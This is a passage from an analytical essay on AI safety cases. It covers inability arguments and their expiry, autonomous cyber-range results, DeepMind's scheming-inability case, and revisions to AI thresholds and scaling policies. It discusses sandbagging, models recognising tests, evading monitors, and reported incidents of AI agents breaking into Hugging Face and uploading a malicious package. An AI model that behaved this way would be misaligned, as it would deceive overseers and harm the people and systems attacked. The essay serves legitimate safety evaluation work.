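3. The model failed the tests.
4. Therefore the model can't cause the harm.

The logic is valid, so any doubt must be about the premises. Only the third is an observation. The first comes from a threat model, and it fails if there is another route to the harm. The second fails if the testers used poor tools or the model underperformed on purpose. A premise can also be true when the developer writes it and false six months later. The argument therefore needs an expiry condition, a date or observation after which the claim lapses unless someone renews it.

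Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish inability arguments from control and trustworthiness arguments. In a control argument, the developer claims that existing safeguards would stop the system from causing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause harm but consistently won't. Inability is the simplest of the three to argue because it requires no claim about safeguards or the system's aims. In 2024, developers mostly relied on inability arguments, often without saying so.

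### The cyber template, level by level

Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI wrote a full template for arguing that a model is unable to cause harm through cyberattacks. The template starts from a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. At each stage they list defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine a step if true.

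| Level | Claim | Support | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind, including cyber risk | Outside assessments and hazard analysis | Several acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one |
| 2 | Neither conventional nor novel cyberattacks pose an unacceptable risk | Tests for conventional attacks; monitoring after release for novel ones | Harm may come faster than anyone can respond |
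| 3 | The model can't enable even the easiest harmful attacks | Risk models checked by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| 4–5 | A model that fails the proxy tasks would fail at the real attack | Trials with people of known skill; expert judgment | Developers may pick tasks on which the model does badly |
| 6 | The test settings cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert advice and existing practice | Volunteers may be less determined than criminals |
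| 7 | The model scored below the threshold, and testers brought out its full ability | Results, records of the runs, independent review | Attackers may have better training data; the model may be sandbagging |

A risk model in this template combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI system can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

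Nobody can test that on a real power station, so the next levels use proxy tasks instead. Goemans and colleagues suggest two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In these exercises, a contestant proves success by finding a hidden string of characters. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search to help them.

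The developer then chooses the test settings. The model might work alone, work with occasional human help, or assist volunteers whose results the testers compare with those of unaided people. The bottom level of the structure is a claim that someone can check, for example that the model did not score above the apprentice level on the vulnerability-finding tasks.

The template saves work by testing only the easiest harmful attacks. If a model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for AI systems than for people, because AI systems have sometimes mastered a hard task before an easier one. Developers should therefore also test a few attacks that human experts consider difficult.

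A safety case, like a threat model, fails if any of its steps fails, so a developer who is 95% sure of each of six independent steps should be only about 74% sure of the whole case. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and leave assigning probabilities to later research.

AISI recommended the template in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* only for systems with low enough abilities. As test scores approach the danger threshold, confidence in the argument should fall, because small errors in the tests or the threshold matter more. More capable systems would need other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. These would usually still include a smaller claim of inability, for instance that the model can't cause harm on purpose.

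### How the best models overtook it

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing commercially sensitive research and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

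A typical run took longer than the five hours in that headline. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had only a goal, with no further guidance, and did their own security research to reach it. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

The result undermines the template in several ways. The template's main risk model is that a system could turn a non-expert into an apprentice, but a person needs very little skill to set a goal for a model that carries out the whole attack by itself. The template also relies on monitoring after release to deal with novel attacks, since nobody could list them in advance. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered novel attacks by AI, and attacks by AI acting alone, to be speculative, but a developer can now test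 for both before release.

AISI disabled the models' safeguards and warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't describe the public versions, so they don't show that any customer could repeat the attack. The results still count against an inability argument, because such an argument claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.

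Zorz lists other limitations that do narrow the conclusion. The simulated company had automated protection on its computers but no staff or AI responding to incidents, one important security feature was off, and the network was small and had no cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A developer could therefore still argue that these models can't defeat a well-defended network with alert staff. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports a similar claim, reporting no successful attacks by that model on fully hardened targets. But this assurance is much weaker than the template's, which was about amateurs.

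Irregular's results also show how proxy tasks can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short exercises in attacking networks and 85% on exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy, where Sol always failed and Astra always succeeded. As in Apple's puzzles, small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If an attack had 20 steps and a model could not recover from a failed one, a success rate of 85% per step would give it a 4% chance of completing the attack, and a rate of 99% would give it an 82% chance. A developer who argues from short tasks should therefore also test the model on at least one long task that combines them.

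The token budget matters too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million, which AISI had used for some earlier estimates, would have cut off at least half of the successful runs, and the testers might have reported a partial inability that didn't exist.

OpenAI had already stopped relying on the argument that a model is unable to cause harm for its most serious category of cyber risk. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model has reached it, but it is enough to prevent a developer from arguing that the model lacks the ability.

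### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind has made an inability argument about scheming, in the broad sense of secretly pursuing aims that the developers didn't intend. The argument, published by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025), is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, couldn't cause severe harm even if its aims were bad. The developer therefore doesn't have to prove that they are good.

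Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its two branches. Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, S that it is as stealthy as the best people, and A that it has basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about itself, its surroundings and its overseers to act on the knowledge. The argument is then:

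1. If H, then both S and A.
2. Not both S and A.
3. Therefore not H.

The first premise needs separate support for each ability. For situational awareness, Phuong and colleagues cite expert opinion. For stealth, they compare the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either.

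Five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness support the second premise. The stealth evaluations include tests of whether a model can conceal what it has done, avoid detection by a monitor and influence a person's decision unnoticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests of concealment and of avoiding a monitor, which are the most informative about stealth. However, the tested models did better than people on two of the five stealth evaluations, and they swayed people's decisions without detection in 35–56% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show situational awareness on the other eleven evaluations. DeepMind concluded that it lacked both abilities, although the argument needs only one of them to be missing.

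### What correlation does to the argument

Needing only one missing ability looks like a generous safety margin. Suppose that after the evaluations there is still a 10% chance that the model has the stealth and a 20% chance that it has the awareness. The chance that it has both is

P(S and A) = P(S) × P(A | S)

If the abilities are independent, a model's being stealthy doesn't change the chance that it is aware. P(A | S) is then 20%, and the chance of both is 2%. If a stealthy model would have a 60% chance of being aware, the chance of both is 6%. If every stealthy model would also be aware, it is 10%, which is the maximum because a model can't be more likely to have both abilities than to have the rarer one.

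The abilities are likely to go together because both depend on planning and on understanding what other people know, skills that developers want to improve because customers find them useful. The evaluations may also share a fault, such as poor scaffolding or a model that recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose the chance that the model has both abilities is 2% if the tests worked and 50% if one fault spoiled both sets, and that the chance of such a fault is 5%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50%, or 4.4%, so even a 5% chance of a shared fault more than doubles the risk.

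The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, because they think either might be enough to cause harm. For example, someone could give an unaware model the information it needs, and an aware model without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If they are right, the risk depends on the chance that the model has at least one ability. With the same figures, that chance is 28% if the abilities are independent and 20% if they are as correlated as possible. Correlation helps this version of the argument, but its lowest risk is still twice the highest risk in DeepMind's version. The disagreement over whether harm needs both abilities therefore matters more than the exact correlation.

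### What the external review found

Six people did the review, each working about a day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that requires authors to deal with every credible doubt before relying on a conclusion. Each reviewer first read the argument alone to avoid being influenced by the others' objections. The group then checked the argument's logic, made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and built counterarguments. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to a clarification of the main claim before they started and comments on a draft near the end.

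The reviewers judged the evaluations by considering the likelihood ratio of the results for each claim, but they gave verbal ratings because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
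| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The broad claims have weak support partly because the eleven awareness evaluations amount to only about three distinct tests, by the reviewers' count. Nine of them are versions of one problem, in which the model has to notice that a setting is preventing it from finishing its task. A model could also fail for lack of persistence or skill with tools, even if it understood its situation. And the evaluations mostly tested the model by itself in a single session, while a system in real use might have a memory, more tools and documents that describe its surroundings.

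If tests only weakly support the claim that a model lacks a capability, confidence in that claim has to come mostly from earlier beliefs. Suppose that "weak" means a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who ends with a 10% chance that the model has top human-level stealth must have started with about 18%. The tests provided some reassurance, but most of it came from the reasons for that low starting estimate.

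The reviewers also challenge the comparison with employees. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change that the usual checks failed to stop, and no stealth was needed.

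CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers chose for severe harm. Both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's evidence is about deliberate sabotage. They still count against the premise, because a scheming model could make a harmful change that looks like an ordinary mistake. Neither event shows that Google's own checks would have missed such a change. That depends on details of Google's oversight that DeepMind did not publish.

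The last major objection is that DeepMind applied its conclusion to the model's immediate successors within four months, without tying this limit to a measurable condition or saying which observation would invalidate the argument. The reviewers consider this a fundamental problem because DeepMind would be working to improve several of the underlying skills during those months.

### DeepMind's own doubts and its defence

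Phuong and colleagues had already published many of these objections. Their list of defeaters includes the following:

- A model might have another superhuman skill, such as writing code that its reviewers can't understand, and so need less stealth.
- AI systems act faster than people and have more opportunities to cause harm.
- Developers might oversee AI systems less closely than employees, because they produce so much work or because close oversight costs too much.
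- The evaluations may be too hard or too specific to reveal an ability that would matter in practice.
- Better scaffolding might improve the results, or the model might have recognized the tests or underperformed on purpose.
- Few people took the tests for comparison, and their scores varied widely.

DeepMind considered these doubts important but still expected the argument to hold in the near future. That expectation is reasonable, because a model that is bad at concealing simple actions is unlikely to manage a long campaign of sabotage against attentive colleagues, and a claim about a few months needs less support than a claim about years. But DeepMind did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable or estimate how likely each defeater was, so readers can't tell whether it thought the chance of a mistake was 1% or 20%.

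The reviewers applied a demanding standard. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they point out that engineers often aim for failure rates of around one in a billion where severe harm is possible. By the rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials, testing alone could support that rate only if the model failed at the harmful task about three billion times in a row. The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind used the argument to decide on deployment or published it as research. If it was research, the missing engineering documents matter less, but the narrow tests and the lack of a condition that would invalidate the argument are weaknesses in either case. The reviewers also praise DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and releasing the evaluations, which made their criticism possible.

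### A company that tried to use the argument

In August 2026, two of the reviewers and four new colleagues tested the argument in another way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. The team tried to include DeepMind's argument in RobotCorp's safety case, as a manufacturer might rely on a supplier's guarantee for a part.

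DeepMind's claim didn't fit RobotCorp's case because it covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. The reviewers' threshold for severe harm was also far too high for RobotCorp, which wanted to prevent any death and any loss above $10 million. A robot could kill someone without coming near that threshold. Because the claim depends on oversight, the August paper concludes that what DeepMind called an inability argument was arguably a control argument.

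The team therefore limited the robots in ways that software can't override and added several independent checks on the code. It kept the inability argument as one of three branches, but found a strong case for removing it and expects to do so in a later version. Most doubts that would defeat an inability argument matter less once other protections don't depend on that argument.

The August paper predicts that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. Its evidence is the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in July. That incident involved a different developer's models, so it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 had the same abilities, but it makes it hard to assume that the next leading model lacks them. An inability argument can still be useful for weaker models, or for particular skills in which the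 best models still fail badly. The paper says that a genuine inability argument, with no assumptions about oversight, would help the many companies that build products on other developers' models.

### Deriving the expiry conditions

From each premise of an inability argument, we can identify an observation that should end the argument. The table lists these observations for the premises in the two cases above.

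| What the argument assumes | When it expires |
|---|---|
| The harm requires the missing ability | An incident or a new analysis reveals a route that doesn't need it |
| The tests would have revealed the ability | Anyone gets the model to succeed with better prompts, tools or training, or finds signs of sandbagging |
| The system in use is the one that the developer tested | The developer changes the model, scaffolding, memory, tools or permissions |
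| The score is well below the dangerous level | The score passes a warning level, or a comparable model from another developer shows the ability |
| People oversee the system as described | Each reviewer has to check more work than the plan allows, or the system gains wider access |
| Ability will grow no faster than expected | The stated date passes |

RobotCorp's safety case includes two of these conditions. It expires after three months, and any change to the model version, scaffolding or permissions requires new checks. Until the updated agent passes them, it can propose changes to the software but can't add them itself.

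A developer can estimate a suitable date from the gap between what a model can do and what the threat requires. Let h be the length of task the model manages in tests, d the length that the threat requires, and u the factor by which better elicitation might lengthen h. If task lengths double every T months, and the developer needs r months to test again and act on the result, then

months of validity = T × log₂(d / (u × h)) − r

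Suppose the model can manage 5-hour tasks, the threat requires 40-hour tasks, the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, and the developer needs two months to respond. If better elicitation might double the length this model can manage, the argument lasts 4 × log₂(40 / 10) − 2 = 6 months. If elicitation might multiply it by 7, as AISI found when it raised the budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the result is about minus one month, which means the argument has already expired.

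The formula assumes smooth growth, which we can't rely on for a single test. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had argued from Sol's failures that its next models couldn't break into such a network either, it would have been wrong about GPT-6 Astra. An argument should therefore cover only tested models, with the date as an outer limit. A fixed model improves only through better elicitation, so its T is likely to be longer.

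External review also has to finish while the argument is still valid. The review of DeepMind's argument took three months and appeared in April 2026, long after DeepMind's four-month claim had expired. It improved the method for later cases but came too late to affect decisions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who wants outside scrutiny of a four-month claim has to give reviewers the material before the four months begin.

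When an inability argument expires, its claim has lost its support, though this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The developer should treat the model as having the ability until new tests show otherwise, and needs to include a plan for that period in the argument from the start. Goemans and colleagues ask for a written procedure for revising the safety case and another for taking the system offline quickly, but they warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. RobotCorp's rule is easier to follow, because the system loses one permission automatically and people can keep using it for other work.

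Anyone can download and keep an open model. The developer can't withdraw those copies or control the tools that people add to them later, so an argument that the model is unable to cause harm has to hold for as long as people might use it. Few such arguments could last that long, and a developer would need to show that the model falls far short of the abilities needed to cause harm.

Safety researchers often rely on these arguments indirectly, for example when they postpone work on sabotage because a developer has reported that its model can't carry it out. They should copy the developer's expiry conditions into their plans, or write their own if the developer published none.

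## Revising a threshold without moving the goalposts

When a claim expires, its author has to renew it, withdraw it or change it. A change may be an improvement, because people who set a threshold years ahead often choose the wrong measure. It may also be a way to avoid admitting that AI has reached the old threshold. AI companies, AI sceptics and people worried about AI have all changed or reinterpreted their thresholds, and critics have accused each group of moving the goalposts.

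### A test based on Lakatos

Popper wanted scientists to say beforehand what would refute a theory. Imre Lakatos thought good scientists often keep a theory after a prediction fails, and can be right to. His 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* describes a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

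Astronomy provides an example of each outcome. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravitation. Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan but honest, because he said where astronomers should look for it. He would have been moving the goalposts if he had responded to the failed searches by declaring Vulcan invisible.

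An honest revision should also reduce someone's confidence. Suppose a sceptic is 60% sure that language models will never do original research. Of this, 40 points rest on a narrow version, that models can't prove hard theorems. The other 20 rest on a broad version, that they can prove theorems but can't choose problems worth solving. A model then proves a famous theorem. The sceptic thinks this had a 5% chance of happening if the narrow version is true, 50% if the broad version is true, and 90% if both are false. The new probability of the sceptical view is

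(0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 25%

The broad version makes up about 21 of the remaining 25 points, so the sceptic is right to adopt it, but would be mistaken to remain 60% sure.

Four questions follow from this:

1. Did the person say how the old threshold turned out, and how far the result changed their confidence?
2. Does the new version rule out something that the old one allowed and that people could observe fairly soon?
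3. Had the person given the reason for the change before they knew the result?
4. Would they have made the same change if the result had gone the other way?

A company's safety policy consists largely of promises, which can't predict new facts, so the second question for a policy is whether the new version forbids anything the old one allowed. A company may still be right to drop a promise that does harm, but it should say openly that it has done so.

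### The sceptics' tests, from chess to ARC-AGI

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess.

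Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. His statement does well on the first question, since he admitted his earlier view was wrong, but poorly on the second, because he didn't identify another activity that does require thought.

The Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, tested common sense with pairs of sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. By 2019 language models were answering more than 90% of such questions correctly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later paper co-written by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models,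 acknowledges in its title that the test had been beaten. The paper also discusses what substitute tasks like this one can reveal about intelligence.

ARC-AGI is a series of tests by the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. Each of the original ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

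In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the cost limit, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine advance, but predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a large computing budget. The version of o3 OpenAI later released scored about 3%. Chollet's revision was therefore progressive in Lakatos's sense. He had also given his reason for it, that skill differs from learning, five years before o3 took the test.

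He also named an end point, writing that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can still create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Replacing a beaten test was therefore part of his plan from the start. However, under this rule, a sceptic can keep replacing tests as long as one such task remains, however minor. A better guide is how long each new test lasts. Models took about five years to do well on the original puzzles, but their best score on ARC-AGI-2 went from a few percent to more than half between March and December 2025. Even if each replacement is made honestly, the sceptic's view can become less likely to be true as the series goes on. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games whose rules the player has to discover, and a group that tracks it should record in advance how long it expects the test to last.

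### Marcus's lists and his bet

In May 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if there were no artificial general intelligence by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He named five tasks that he expected AI to be unable to do by then:

- understand a film well enough to explain what is happening
- read a novel and answer questions about it reliably
- cook competently in any kitchen
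- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

AI would have to do at least three for Marcus to lose. Musk didn't accept.

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It covers ten tasks and runs to the end of 2027. The list keeps four of the five tasks from 2022 and drops cooking. The new tasks are to write accurate short biographies, write legal briefs without invented cases, master new video games quickly, and produce three works with little or no human help: a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI can do at least eight of the ten, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000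 to one of Marcus's choice.

This bet keeps the old tasks and has a date and a panel of judges, which makes it a much better record than a new complaint after every release. But the standard is now harder to meet. Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a major prize, so AI can't complete eight without doing at least one of them. If a system did only the other seven, Marcus would win the bet against Brundage but could still have reason to change his mind. The system would have done four of the five tasks from 2022, enough to meet the earlier standard two years early.

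The stakes are also lopsided. Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus breaks even at 9%, so he could reasonably accept the bet without thinking that AI would probably fail.

The mathematical results of 2026 make some of the tasks look much closer to completion than they did in 2024. The Riemann proof is in a form that a computer can check, though this doesn't show that a model can translate any published proof on request. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are also candidates for the Nobel-level discovery, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether a proof by Alpöge and Claude involved "little or no" human help. Redwood's software trials suggest that 10,000 lines is no longer a long program for a model, but the task also requires the model to write bug-free code reliably. The two men could still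 agree on these interpretations before anyone asks for a ruling.

### Whether GPT-4 should have reassured the worriers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) contends that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers somewhat less pessimistic. His argument concerns what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as people would. He asks readers not to take him as claiming that MIRI said AI would fail to understand human values.

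Barnett argues that a system could understand human values and still not solve this problem, because it might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgment openly when asked, and it usually answers moral questions sensibly and follows the intention behind an instruction. He concludes that people could soon use a successor's answers as an adequate "human value function", about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

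He quotes several older texts to show that MIRI had expected this to be hard:

- Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes imagines a device that grants a request to get someone's mother out of a burning building. Distance from the building is a bad goal, because the wisher also cares whether she is alive and unhurt.
- In a 2016 paper on value learning, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".
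- In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional portrayal of AI.

In Barnett's summary, which he admits may be unfair, MIRI's researchers reply that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values. MIRI's earlier research agenda, from 2017, supports them, stating that it isn't enough to build systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", because people must also build them to pursue those goals. The agenda compares this with humans, who know that sex evolved for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

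But the same passage of the agenda also supports Barnett. It describes writing out people's full intentions for a machine as "implausible if not impossible", and proposes that systems learn them from data instead. Soares's talk likewise treats learning the right objective and making a system pursue it as separate tasks, both critical. The texts therefore show that MIRI expected both problems to be hard. They refute both the claim that MIRI invented the problem of caring after GPT-4 and any claim that it had only ever worried about caring.

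MIRI's clearest error was about timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky quoted with approval a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suspects that MIRI expected AI to understand language only just before it became generally intelligent, too late for that understanding to help with alignment. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect the abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI".

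How much MIRI should have changed its view depends on how hard it had thought each problem was. Suppose safety requires solving both, and a researcher estimates a 50% chance of specifying values well enough and an independent 10% chance of making an AI pursue them. The chance of success is then 5%. If the researcher raises the first figure to 90% because of GPT-4, the chance of success nearly doubles to 9%, which is still low. If the first figure was already 85%, the chance rises only from 8.5% to 9%. The older texts describe both problems as hard without saying how hard each one was, so each side can assume the number it prefers.

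MIRI's reply does well on the third of the four questions, because its reason was in print years earlier. Bensinger's concession on the first question covers language but not value identification. The second question is the most troublesome, because if the claim that "the AI understands but doesn't care" is compatible with good behaviour until the day a system takes control, nobody can observe evidence against it in time. Barnett did better on this question by offering to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. He also thinks MIRI's current beliefs matter far more than whether it was wrong ten years ago.

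### Well-behaved models as evidence in 2026

By 2026, models could act on instructions over long periods, so people could judge what they did as well as what they said. Some of their actions were alarming. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentions the break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software. These incidents don't look like misunderstood instructions. If a model can explain why breaking into another company's computers is wrong and does it anyway, that fits the claim that it is harder to make a model care about what is right than to make it understand it.

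Other evidence is more reassuring. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorized target in the test that OpenAI built after the break-in. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes companies can build AI safely. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI may become increasingly able "to detect and manipulate testing", and gives this as a reason for not guaranteeing that Anthropic can always make a strong case against sabotage.

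Good behaviour should still count as some evidence of safety. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that present alignment methods will work on far more capable systems. If the methods will work, a current model has a 90% chance of behaving well in a set of tests. If they won't, it still has a 60% chance, because it may have recognized the tests or be too weak for the problem to appear. Good behaviour then raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 60%, and bad behaviour lowers it to 20%. Someone who treats the Hugging Face break-in as strong evidence of danger must therefore accept good behaviour as weak evidence of safety. Otherwise they are reasoning like the accusers Friedrich Spee described, who took both good and bad conduct as proof of guilt.

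Worried researchers could make their view easier to refute by naming a result they expect, such as more frequent misbehaviour when the models' ability to recognize a test is suppressed. If suppressing it hardly increases misbehaviour in several successive generations of models, these researchers should become less confident. Optimists could commit to becoming less confident if it does increase misbehaviour.

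### Anthropic's if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a model shows a stated capability. In September 2023, Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on such commitments. For example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could help people make dangerous weapons. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

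In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as the company's public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until its safeguards made the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The table lists the most important revisions.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
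|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An argument that a model is far enough from a threshold replaced tests specified in advance; full testing every six months instead of three | Fixed tests go out of date, and frequent testing left less time for good testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests early | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
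| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | The threats at that level didn't warrant it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; added a safety roadmap and regular risk reports | If careful companies stop alone, less careful ones set the pace |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the AI research threshold, even if AI is making it much faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement |

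Each reason is plausible, but most of these changes gave Anthropic more freedom, and some came when the old rule was about to constrain it. The company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3. In its running history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that before version 2.0 it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation such as letting the model reason in writing, and that the tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic therefore reported its results under the old rules, as the first question requires, but then relaxed two of the rules it had missed by extending the interval between tests and dropping the fixed margin.

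### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said the policy had worked in some ways. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and other companies had followed its example. Anthropic had also expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could then show governments the evidence and call for action. But it found a "zone of ambiguity", in which it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold.

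Anthropic's example is biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, since someone with good advice may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

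Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty by introducing the safeguards anyway. That was feasible for ASL-3, but the higher levels would have required much more. One of them appeared to require protecting models from the most capable state attackers, which RAND considers impossible at present without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined these levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

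Expensive consequences also bias the decision about whether a threshold has been reached. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so could have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Inability arguments involve the same conflict of interest, because the developer chooses the tests and benefits if the model fails them.

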